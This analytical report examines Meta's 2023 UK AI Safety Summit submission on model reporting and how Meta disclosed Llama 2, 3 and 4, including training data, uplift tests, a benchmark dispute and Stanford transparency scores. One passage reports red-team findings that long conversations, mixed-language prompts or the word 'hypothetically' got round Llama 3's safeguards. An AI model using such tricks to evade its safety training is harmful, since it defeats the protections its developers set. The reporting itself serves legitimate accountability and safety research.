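# Meta's 2023 AI Safety Summit submission on model reporting, and its transparency record since

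## What Meta told the UK government in October 2023

In October 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, published a written account of its AI safety policies. The UK government had asked for it ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, a meeting of governments, leading AI companies, civil society and academics, according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Unlike most of the other companies asked, Meta released its main language model, Llama 2, as open weights, and much of its account reflects that choice. Anyone who accepted the licence could download the trained parameters and run the model themselves.

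The Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked AI companies for their safety policies in September, and the answers appeared on Friday 27 October. The UK Government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, names Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The government's page collecting the policies, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety: companies AI safety policies* (2023), also includes Inflection. The government asked about nine areas, among them red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), the security of model weights and the control of training data. This report concerns the area called "model reporting and information sharing", whose stated purposes were to give governments a better view of what developers were building and to help users decide whether and how to use it.

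AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, dates Meta's submission to 20 October, a week before its publication. The quotations from Meta (2023) below come from AGORA's copy, which is unofficial, dates from September 2024 and may lack footnotes and tables.

### What the government counted as good reporting

On the day the policies appeared, the UK government also published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a companion paper to help people read them. The government called the paper a menu for the few companies at the cutting edge and said it was not mandating any combination of practices. Some of the practices, such as model cards, were already common, while others were ideas for the future.

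Much of the chapter on model reporting covers what developers could tell governments. Before training a frontier model, a developer could describe the model and its data to the relevant authority, state the most computing power it planned to use and who would supply it, and explain why the training run was safe enough to start. During training, it could share test results, including any unexpected dangerous capabilities. At deployment, it could provide training details, the results of internal and external evaluations, the time and expertise spent on them, and the model's risks before and after safety measures. It would also report security incidents and near-misses to the authorities.

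The public would get a less detailed version, for instance a model card, which is a short structured document on a model's design, training, intended uses, test results and limits. The UK Government advised developers to leave out anything that exposes a model's weaknesses, spreads dangerous capabilities or is commercially sensitive. It gave detailed information on training data as an example of commercially sensitive information, which a company could still share with government or regulators. Under this scheme, a company could keep its data sources out of a public paper and still count as a good reporter if it told the government.

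### The documents Meta listed

Meta opened its section on model reporting with the White House Commitments, voluntary pledges that it and other AI companies had made to the US government in July 2023. It quoted the second pledge, in which companies promise to "Work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. It then described what it had published with Llama 2.

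The launch site came first, for anyone who was curious about the model or wanted to download it. Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 on 18 July as free for research and commercial use, with Microsoft as preferred partner. The site held the download request form, but it disclosed little itself and mostly linked to other material.

Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) is a 22-page manual for developers who build products on Llama 2, though Meta told the UK government that it hoped policy professionals would read it too. It takes a developer through choosing a use, fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples), filtering what goes in and comes out, and giving users a way to report problems. Nearly all of this is advice about the developer's own product. Meta's model gets a single page, with the information that its training data came from "a broad set of diverse,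 publicly available online data", mostly in English. For more, the guide refers developers to the research paper. (Meta revised the guide for later models.)

The licence and its use policy apply to everyone who downloads the model. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits breaking the law or violating others' rights, activities that risk death or injury (including military uses and weapons development), and deception. It also requires developers to tell end users about known dangers of the systems they build, which places a transparency duty on Meta's customers. The policy contains nothing about how Llama 2 works, but it does meet one item on the UK list, which is to tell downstream users what the terms of service prohibit.

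Meta noted that the research paper and the model card are for readers with some technical knowledge. The card, an appendix to the paper, gives the released sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), the training dates (January to July 2023), the cutoff of the pretraining data (September 2022), the estimated carbon emissions (539 tonnes) and the intended uses (commercial and research use in English). It also includes a warning that Meta had tested the model only in English.

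The last items were for consumers. When Meta announced an assistant and other AI features for its apps that autumn, it also published two system cards, one on text generation and one on image generation, adding to the 22 it already had. Meta uses "system card" to mean a plain explanation of how a feature works, with an interactive demonstration, usage tips and a note on data. Other developers use the term for long technical safety reports.

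Meta's *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023) describes these consumer models as custom models built on Llama 2's foundation. In the submission's later section on data, Meta said it had used public Facebook and Instagram posts to train the models behind the new features, but had used no Meta user data to train Llama 2. Readers therefore could not learn from the Llama 2 paper what data the new assistant had been trained on.

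### What the Llama 2 paper disclosed and withheld

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) is by far the most informative item on the list. It describes two phases of training. In pretraining, the model learned to predict text from a corpus of 2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), 40% more than its predecessor had. Fine-tuning began with 27,540 example answers and continued with 1,418,091 comparisons. For each comparison, a person wrote a prompt, read two answers and picked the better one. These comparisons are the source of the "over one million new human-annotated examples" in the submission.

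Meta used the comparisons to train reward models, which score answers, and the paper gives the formula. For a prompt x with a chosen answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m )

where r is the score, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and m is a margin that is larger when the annotator had a stronger preference. The quantity is small only if the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by comfortably more than the margin. One reward model scored helpfulness and another safety, and Meta then trained the chat model to earn high scores from both. The paper also has learning rates, batch sizes and data counts, so another laboratory with its own annotators could attempt something close to the same fine-tuning.

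To test safety, raters judged answers to roughly 2,000 adversarial prompts (1,351 single questions and 623 longer conversations) on a five-point scale, with the bottom two grades counting as violations. Over 350 people took part in red teaming. Successful attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour over several rounds.

Touvron and colleagues also reported weaknesses in Meta's models and safety testing. Before fine-tuning, the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models produced more toxic text than the Llama 1 models closest in size. The content standards used to compare safety with rival models probably favoured Meta's models. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it lacked time to red-team the model sufficiently.

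The paper gives much less detail on the gravest risks. Meta tested whether the models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and reported that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated". Meta repeated the phrase in its submission to the UK. Neither document explains what the tests were, who ran them or what "marginal" meant. There may be good reason to keep the methods out of a public paper, and the UK's list allows for that, but under that list the government would still receive the full evaluation.

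The other large gap is the pretraining data. The paper reports that 89.7% of the corpus was in English and that a classifier rated about 0.2% of documents as probably toxic. For the fine-tuning stage, it names seven outside collections of preference data, from Anthropic, OpenAI, StackExchange and others, and gives the exact number of comparisons in each. But it describes the source of the 2 trillion pretraining tokens only as a "new mix of publicly available online data". Touvron and colleagues did not name the sources or give their proportions. They also did not identify the sites they removed for holding too much personal information, or "the most factual sources", to which they gave extra weight.

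The other documents do not supply the missing information either. The guide refers readers to the paper, the model card describes the data as coming from "publicly available sources", and Meta reused the model card's wording almost exactly in the data section of the submission. A novelist or website owner could not learn from any of the four documents whether Meta had trained on their work.

### What the section committed Meta to

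On a close reading, Meta told the UK government very little about model reporting. It wrote almost entirely in the past tense, saying it had "developed and shared" documents when it released Llama 2. It did not commit in that section to publishing a paper, a card or a guide for its next model. In the section on security, by contrast, Meta promised that for unreleased frontier models it "will limit access to those model weights" to staff who need it.

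Meta's evidence also doesn't match the pledge it quoted. The second White House Commitment is about companies and governments informing each other, but everything on Meta's list is a public document or a consumer explainer, and the section names no office, forum or procedure for telling a government anything. Elsewhere in the submission, Meta described Open Loop, its programme for trying out draft policies with policymakers, and some work with researchers at Berkeley on a risk-management standard. Neither is a route for reporting that a model in training has turned out to be dangerous.

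In Meta's defence, governments can read public papers, and it was not obvious in October 2023 which body a company should inform. The UK government conceded in its companion paper that the right authorities might not exist yet, and the Prime Minister confirmed plans for an AI Safety Institute only on 26 October, six days after the date on Meta's submission. Still, a company can promise to inform governments before it knows which body to tell.

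A different pledge fits Meta's documents better, but Meta did not mention it in this section. In the sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agree to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". This pledge covers future releases, which nothing in Meta's section does. The reports should cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

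The words "within scope" matter because, where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to ones "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. Llama 2 was well short of it. Its own paper reports 68.9 against GPT-4's 86.4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 29.9 against 67.0 on HumanEval, a programming test. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out at the time that the commitments left out any system no more capable than GPT-4 (CNAS, 2023).

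So the sixth commitment did not oblige Meta to publish anything about Llama 2, and Meta deserves some credit for publishing as much as it did. The clause leaves unclear which later models it covers. If "current" means July 2023, any later Llama that clearly surpassed GPT-4 would be covered. If it means the time of each release, a company that always releases models slightly behind the leader's might never have to publish a report. The wording seems to me to favour the fixed date, since it refers to "currently released models" and lists them, but it does not settle the matter.

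The second commitment mentions no particular models, so on a plain reading the capability threshold does not apply to it, although its explanatory text is mostly about frontier systems. If that is right, the pledge to share information with governments already applied to Meta in full, and Meta's answer left that part blank.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, came closer to stating a general principle when the company signed the White House commitments in July. "As we develop new AI models", he said in a statement quoted in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, companies "should be transparent about how their systems work". This is a fair standard for later releases, but it doesn't commit Meta to any particular document.

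### How reviewers scored the submission

Within days, 15 researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, had assessed the six original submissions against the government's list. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* scored each company on 42 practices, with two points for a practice it clearly met, one for a possible match and none for a miss, and ranked Meta last.

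| Company | Share of available points |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Amazon | 58% |
| Meta | 48% |

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues attributed Meta's low mark mainly to the security of model weights and the prevention of misuse, where a company that gives its weights away can hardly score well, rather than to model reporting. On reporting, they faulted Amazon instead, partly for not mentioning model cards. They found that no company did particularly well on sharing information with government authorities, so Meta's silence there was ordinary. Their assessment was quick, gave all 42 practices equal weight, and measured what companies had written, in some cases perhaps before they had seen the final list. In the same month, Meta ranked first in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what developers have actually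 disclosed about a model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, also put Meta last. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares called Meta's policy "far worse than Amazon's", which he had placed well below the rest. His colleague Matthew Gray summed up Meta's attitude as "Believes in open source; fighting the brief at several points." They objected mostly to the release of model weights.

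### Whether open weights are a form of transparency

Meta replied to such critics that releasing the weights is itself a way of being open, and a safer one. Touvron and colleagues argued that open releases "promote transparency" and let the whole AI community examine current systems' risks. In the submission, Meta accepted that not every model is suitable for open release, but added that thousands of outside contributors find problems faster than one company can. The Berkeley researchers, for example, had used Llama 2 to test and improve their draft risk standard. Access to the weights has a real advantage that no model card provides. Outsiders can run tests on their own machines that the developer never thought of, repeat them as often as they like and publish the results without asking permission, whereas a company that offers its model only through its own servers can withdraw or change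 it at any time.

MIRI thought reporting to governments was "clearly good" and wanted more of it, but Soares opposed publishing model weights and algorithmic ideas to everyone. He argued that this makes a race harder to slow by adding to the number of actors, leaves a public trail from which others can reconstruct a dangerous insight, and encourages a habit of sharing without much thought for the long-term consequences. He held that such publication was already doing more harm than good in 2023 and that at some point, "possibly in a few decades, possibly next year", open release would guarantee human extinction. The harm from Llama 2 is hard to see, so how much weight his argument deserves depends on how dangerous one expects later models to become.

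The UK government took a position between the two. In a passage quoted by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, it said that open access to low-risk models can improve understanding of safety through public scrutiny, but that developers of open models have less oversight of how people use them. A company that serves its model through an interface can watch for abuse and roll the model back. Meta could offer a web form, a bug-reporting page and an email address for reporting licence violations. It wrote only "See response above" under the government's heading on monitoring for misuse after deployment.

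Researchers can answer only some of the questions in the UK's chapter on reporting from a model's weights. They can measure how a downloaded model behaves, but they cannot tell from the weights which websites it learned from, what the weapons tests found or why the company judged the release acceptable. When Meta (2024) defended open release to a US government agency the following March, it promised better and safer products, faster innovation and a larger market. These are benefits of having the model, and none of them requires Meta to disclose how it made the model. Meta had drawn this distinction itself a month before the summit. *Building generative AI responsibly* (2023), a Meta report cited in the submission, describes two ways to build openly: making the technology widely available, and "being transparent about how these features are built". For the second, outsiders depend on what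 Meta chooses to publish with each new model.

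## What Meta published with Llama 3 and Llama 4

Meta documented Llama 3 in more detail than Llama 2, but the most informative document came three months after the first Llama 3 models. For Llama 4, a year later, Meta published no research paper and described its tests for the most serious risks without giving the results. The table compares the documents for all three generations. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. Meta trained Llama 2 on an older, slower type of processor.

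| | Llama 2 (July 2023) | Llama 3 (April and July 2024) | Llama 4 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | With the release | Three months after the first models | None |
| Data sources | "Publicly available"; no Meta user data | The same, plus shares by type of content | Public, licensed and Meta user data; no shares |
| Tokens | 2 trillion | 15.6 trillion (largest model) | About 40 trillion (Scout), 22 trillion (Maverick) |
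| Compute | 3.3 million GPU-hours | 7.7 million GPU-hours (April models); 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (largest model) | 7.38 million GPU-hours |
| Emissions | 539 tonnes | 2,290 tonnes (April models) | 1,999 tonnes |
| Weapons and cyber tests | "Marginal" findings, no method | Method and overall result | Method in outline, no result |
| Outside testing | Contractors and vendors in red teaming | Unnamed outside experts in the weapons test | No outside tester named |

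### Llama 3: the models in April, the paper in July

Meta released the first two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 18 April 2024. It published a model card, a licence, a use policy and an updated Responsible Use Guide with them, but no paper. Because its largest model was still in training, Meta (2024) promised in the launch post to "publish a detailed research paper once we are done training Llama 3". Meta kept this promise, which was firmer than anything in the reporting section of its UK submission.

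Until July, readers had to rely on the model card. Meta described the training data there as "A new mix of publicly available online data", almost exactly the phrase it had used for Llama 2. It said that fine-tuning had used over 10 million human-annotated examples and that neither pretraining nor fine-tuning had included Meta user data. According to the launch post, the corpus was seven times larger than Llama 2's, contained four times more code, and was over 5% non-English.

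The April card also mentions an uplift test for weapons, which compared what people achieved with the model's help to what they achieved with web search alone. Meta wrote that outside experts had taken part, but didn't give the result. In April, the public had to take Meta's word that the release was safe, and Meta could not recall the weights if it proved unsafe.

The paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), appeared on 23 July with a 405-billion-parameter model. Its results are all for the updated July versions, which Meta calls Llama 3.1. Meta trained the largest on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, almost 50 times as many as for the largest Llama 2. An outsider can check that figure, because training a model of this kind takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

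6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The paper also explains how Meta chose the model's size. Its researchers trained many small models, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters, and extrapolated from them to the full computing budget. This suggested a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta built. The paper also counts the hardware faults that interrupted training, including 148 from faulty processors and 72 from processor memory.

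The paper describes the training data in much more detail than the Llama 2 paper did. About half of the tokens were general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. Meta describes how it removed duplicates (by web address, by document and by line), which kinds of site it filtered out, and how it used Llama 2 to label examples of good text for training its quality filters. Another laboratory could build a similar pipeline from this description but could not assemble the same corpus, because Meta named neither the websites nor the other collections it used. Meta says that "much of the data" came from the web but does not say where the rest came from.

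### The books that Meta did not name

The novelist Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors sued Meta for copyright infringement in California in July 2023. In January 2025, the court in that case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, unsealed internal documents showing that Meta staff had downloaded books from Library Genesis, an online library of pirated copies. According to one memo, Meta's generative AI team had approval to use the library for Llama 3 after the question was escalated to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. The memo's list of precautions included not disclosing this use publicly.

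Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025, holding that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use on the evidence before him. He stressed that the authors had argued their case badly and that he was not ruling such training lawful in general. He left open a separate claim that Meta had unlawfully distributed books while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

The ruling is about copyright and doesn't settle whether Meta's documentation was adequate. The phrase "publicly available" is too broad to tell readers much, since it covers a government website, a newspaper's front page and, arguably, a stolen novel that anyone can download from a pirate library. Meta also had a reason to stay vague. Its early 2023 paper on the first Llama listed a collection of pirated books among its sources, and writers who sued Meta relied on that admission. Meta published no such list with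 Llama 2 or Llama 3, so a novelist who wanted to know whether Meta had used her work for Llama 3 learned far more from the lawsuit than from the paper.

### How Meta tested Llama 3 for dangerous help

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* at least describes experiments on the gravest risks, which the Llama 2 paper had dismissed in a phrase. To test whether the model helps with cyberattacks, Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, half experienced in offensive security and half novices. They first attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and the 405-billion-parameter model. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Because everyone used the model second, practice might have made it look more helpful than it was, which makes the lack of a gain a little more convincing.

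In the chemical and biological study, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. One group of teams had only the internet, while the other also had Llama 3, connected to web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success. The teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher, whether Meta pooled the results or split them by model size or type of weapon. Meta concluded that the release carried a low risk.

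The design is reasonable, and giving the model search tools and papers was a fair way to bring out what it could do. But Meta's account leaves out the number of teams, their scores and the smallest gain the study could have detected. Meta writes that it checked in advance that the sample was large enough, but readers can't check the calculation. Finding no significant difference among a few dozen people is weak evidence that none exists. The account also doesn't mention a trial with the safety training removed, although anyone with the weights can try to remove it.

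Meta is quite frank about weaknesses elsewhere in the paper. Its red team found that long conversations tended to produce more harmful answers, and that mixing languages in one prompt, or sometimes just adding the word "hypothetically", could get round the safeguards. Llama Guard 3, a filter Meta released alongside the model, cut rule-breaking answers in English by 86% when it checked both questions and answers, but also roughly doubled refusals of harmless requests.

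In the paper, Meta's largest model scored 87.3 on MMLU and 89.0 on HumanEval, against 85.1 and 86.6 for an early 2024 version of GPT-4. If the White House pledge to report on frontier models refers to the frontier of July 2023, this was probably the first Llama model it covered. Meta published a report that covers safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial testing, so on that reading it largely kept the pledge.

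### Llama 4: a launch post instead of a paper

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network to process each token. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses 17 billion for each token. Meta also previewed Behemoth, a much larger model that was still in training and whose outputs Meta had used to help train the released models.

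Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), is the fullest account of how it built the Llama 4 models. It has a fair amount of technical content. For example, Meta threw out more than half of its fine-tuning examples as too easy, and it alternated between training Maverick and using it to pick harder prompts. But the post mentions a "novel distillation loss function" without giving it, whereas the Llama 2 paper printed its formulas and settings. The post also describes MetaP, a new technique for choosing learning rates, in just two sentences, so an engineer could get ideas from it but could not reproduce the work.

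Meta does not seem to have published a research paper on Llama 4. The OSAI Index, a European project that grades how open AI models are, found no preprint, only a web page with a general introduction. *The Llama 4 Herd* (January 2026) has almost the same title as Meta's Llama 3 paper, but it is an independent survey of already published material and relies on Meta's own announcement for the training methods. In August 2026, Meta's *Llama 4* page still offered Scout and Maverick for download.

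According to the Llama 4 model card, as reproduced on NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* page, Meta trained Llama 4 on public and licensed data and on "information from Meta's products and services". This included public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with the Meta AI assistant. Meta had kept user data out of Llama 2 and the April 2024 models, and it reported the change plainly.

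The rest of the data section is less detailed than in the Llama 3 paper. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, an item-by-item record by the research centre behind the Transparency Index, Meta did not name its main public datasets or the companies that licensed data to it. It also did not break the data down by language or subject, or explain how it cleaned the data. In 2024 it had published a rough breakdown and many pages on cleaning. However, Stanford CRFM found that Meta named its web crawler and explained how site owners can block it, which lets them limit future collection but doesn't tell them what Meta already holds.

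The token counts are also hard to reconcile. The model card lists about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick, while the launch post gives "more than 30 trillion" for the overall mixture. Meta may have trained Scout on some data more than once, but neither document explains the difference.

Llama 4's reported emissions of 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide cover only Scout and Maverick, so they don't necessarily represent an improvement on the 2,290 tonnes for the first two Llama 3 models. The total excludes Behemoth, which Meta was training on 32,000 processors, although Maverick learned partly by imitating it.

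Meta's reporting regressed most on severe risks. According to the card on NVIDIA's site, Meta tested whether Llama 4 could help malicious actors with chemical and biological weapons, and whether it could automate cyberattacks or find and exploit security flaws. The card gives no results for any of these tests, whereas in 2024 Meta at least said it had found no significant uplift. Meta did publish results on the less consequential subject of political bias. In the launch post, it said that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2%, and that answers with a strong political lean were half as common.

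Meta said that Maverick beat GPT-4o on a broad range of benchmarks. On the same reading of the White House pledge, the pledge therefore also covered Llama 4, and a report without safety test results does not meet it.

### The developer guide and the use policy

Meta revised the Responsible Use Guide several times, making it more useful to developers but including less about its own model. The April 2024 edition kept the page on the foundation model, where Meta again described the training data as "publicly available online data". In the July edition, Meta warned developers that it had safety-tuned Llama 3.1 only for the eight languages in the model card. By September, for Llama 3.2, Meta had added sections on images, coding, languages and tool calls, in which a model operates other software, but had removed the description of where the training data came from. With Llama 4, Meta renamed the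 document the Developer Use Guide and added advice on agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

The use policy changed less. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* keeps the main prohibitions from Llama 2 and the duty to warn end users. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* again requires anyone who uses the model to follow such a policy. But the April 2024 licence barred people from using Llama 3's output to improve other companies' language models. The Llama 4 licence allows this, which gives outsiders more freedom to build on the model but no more information about it.

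### The version of Maverick that topped the rankings

The launch post also started a dispute over a benchmark score. LMArena is a website where people ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into an Elo score, as in chess, so a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes against it. Meta advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. That score put it above GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

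Testers soon noticed that the version on LMArena differed from the one people could download. Meta had mentioned in its fine print that the experimental version was "optimized for conversationality", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Two days after the release, LMArena said in a statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head votes, promised to test the downloadable version and tightened its rules.

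Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", and an executive denied that Meta had manipulated Llama 4 to score higher. The unmodified Maverick ranked below months-old rivals when LMArena tested it, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* coverage. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the team had fudged the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks.

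Researchers who studied LMArena found that Meta had also privately tested as many as 27 models there in one month before the launch, according to a news report that the Nexa Center circulated on its mailing list. Private testing can inflate a score even without tuning. If a company tests 27 equally good models and reports the best score, luck alone will put that score about two standard errors above the true value. LMArena called the researchers' framing misleading and said it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. But Maverick's published score came from a version that Meta had not released.

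Meta used the word "experimental", so it did not entirely conceal the substitution. But a buyer comparing models would have taken 1417 as the score of the released model. The episode also partly supports Meta's argument that open weights are a form of transparency, since outsiders could run the released Maverick and see the difference.

### What the Frontier AI Framework required

Two months before releasing Llama 4, Meta published its rules for catastrophic risks, the *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025), in line with safety commitments it had signed in May 2024. The framework sets three levels of risk for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe, and Meta cannot reduce the danger, Meta stops development. If the model gives significant help towards such a scenario but does not enable it, Meta keeps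 it inside a core research team until safeguards bring the risk down. Meta can release models below that level. The framework gives no numerical threshold for "significant", and senior managers make the final assessment.

The framework also has a short section on transparency, in which Meta planned to "continue sharing relevant information" through "artefacts like model cards and research papers". The UK submission had no forward-looking statement like this, although this one is weaker than a promise. Meta released Llama 4 two months later with a model card but no research paper.

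Nothing in the transparency section obliges Meta to publish the risk level it gives a model, and for Llama 4 it apparently did not. Neither the model card nor the launch post mentions the framework. Since Meta may release only models in the lowest category, it presumably put Llama 4 there. Or it may have decided that the framework did not apply, because the rules cover only models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. An outside reader cannot tell which, and the two possibilities are quite different. In the first case Meta had reached a conclusion about the risk of catastrophe and kept it to itself, and in the second it had not needed to reach one. (Meta replaced the framework in 2026.)

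### Access for governments

Meta's UK submission did not say how the company would inform governments. At Bletchley Park, governments and companies including Meta had agreed that governments should have a part in testing new models before release. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that the UK's AI Safety Institute was still struggling to get pre-release access from most of the leading companies, including Meta. Nick Clegg told *Politico* that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

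Clegg had a point, since a dozen national institutes demanding separate tests would slow every release and mostly repeat each other's work. But early access matters more for Meta than for its rivals, because once Meta releases a model's open weights, it is too late for a government to find a serious problem. Preferring one institute would address this concern if that institute tested the models before release. The Llama 4 model card and launch post do not mention testing by any government, including those of the US and UK.

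## How Stanford's index scored Meta, 2023 to 2025

The main outside measure of Meta's disclosures is the Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities launched in October 2023, the month of Meta's submission. Meta had the highest score that year but ranked ninth of 13 companies in December 2025. It fell partly because the researchers had rewritten most of the questions and changed how they collect the answers.

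### How the index works

Each edition has 100 indicators, and a company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough about its main model. The indicators come in three groups. The first covers what goes into a model, such as data, human labour, computing power and energy. The second covers the model itself, including its size, abilities, risks and safeguards. The third covers distribution and use, including the rules for users and what the company does about misuse after release.

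Two researchers score each item separately and then settle their disagreements. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scorers initially agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Each company then sees its draft score and can contest it, clarify its answers or disclose more. In 2025 this stage raised the average score by almost 10 points.

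For the 2023 edition, the researchers searched for public information. Since 2024, they have asked companies to fill in a report on all 100 indicators, and then published the reports. Meta filled one in for both 2024 and 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers wrote reports for six important companies that did not agree to write their own.

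### From first to last

Six companies appear in all three editions. Of these, Meta went from first to last.

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Meta's lead over the average had already shrunk from 17 points to 2 by May 2024, when its score was at its highest. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) explains that the researchers scored Llama 2 in both of the first two editions. Companies had sent in their reports that February, two months before Llama 3 came out. Meta gained six points with the same model and the same indicators. OpenAI gained one point and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 50,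 also with the same models as before. Asking companies to write a report can evidently, by itself, change a score by a little or a lot.

Because of their dates, these editions also never scored Llama 3. The score fell from 60 for a model from July 2023 to 31 for one from April 2025, and the long Llama 3 paper came out in between. That paper covered training compute and data cleaning, for which Llama 4 got no points, so scoring Llama 3 would probably have shown a later and steeper fall.

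### Where Meta won and lost points

Meta lost points in all three groups of indicators. The rows below are only roughly comparable because the researchers moved some indicators about release from the third group to the second in 2025.

| Group | Llama 2 (2024 edition) | Llama 4 (2025 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| What goes into the model | 15 of 32 | 7 of 34 |
| The model itself | 25 of 33 | 12 of 30 |
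| Distribution and use | 20 of 35 | 12 of 36 |

In the first group, Meta earned points for disclosing the size of Llama 4's training data, the name of its web crawler and the model's carbon emissions. Wan and colleagues note that no other American technology giant disclosed anything about the environmental impact of training. Meta got no point for energy because it reported the processor time (7.38 million hours) and the peak power of each processor (700 watts) but not the total energy used. Multiplying the two gives about 5,200 megawatt-hours. Meta also lost the point for computing power because it reported hours instead of operations.

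Meta still scored higher than OpenAI and Anthropic on inputs, earning seven points when neither of them got more than three. It fell behind them on safety, earning one of the five points for risks and none of the five for mitigations, which are measures taken in training to make a model safer. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned three points for risks and four for mitigations.

Stanford CRFM's item-by-item record shows why. When asked for the results of its risk evaluations, Meta quoted only the passage of its Frontier AI Framework on how managers review a model, and it named no outside testers. For mitigations, it cited the latest version of its Llama Guard filter, but the scorers replied that the filter is a separate product and doesn't show how Meta trained Llama 4 itself. Meta did get a point for the framework's risk thresholds. The record also quotes one finding from the model card that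 is missing from the copy on NVIDIA's site: Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". This finding has no supporting scores, and there is no equivalent for chemical and biological weapons.

In the last group, Meta got four of five points for safeguards and guidance for developers, but none for data on how people use the model. The published subtotals imply that it also got none of the three points for accountability, one of which is for disclosing the commitments a company has made to governments. Meta had signed such commitments in Washington and at Bletchley Park, so that point should have been easy to earn.

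Some of these losses concern information that Meta used to publish. Wan and colleagues identify several items that Meta disclosed for Llama 2 and not for Llama 4:

- the number of processors used in training (16,000 in the 2024 report, and only the type and total hours in 2025)
- the instructions given to the people who produced training examples
- the stages of training and the objective of each
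- the kinds of request the model should refuse, which the Llama 2 paper had grouped into crime, hateful or harmful content, and unqualified advice.

### How much of the fall is Meta's doing

Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025, while 36 were altered and 55 are new. Several became stricter. Until 2024 a company could earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. An evaluation counts as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and prompts. A few became easier. Companies now need to name only their five largest data sources, and they can earn some points by explaining that a supplier holds the information.

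The cleanest test would be to regrade the Llama 2 report under the 2025 rules. Failing that, one can look at how other companies fared under the same change. Amazon fell by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14 and Mistral by 37:

(2 + 5 + 6 + 14 + 37) / 5 = 12.8

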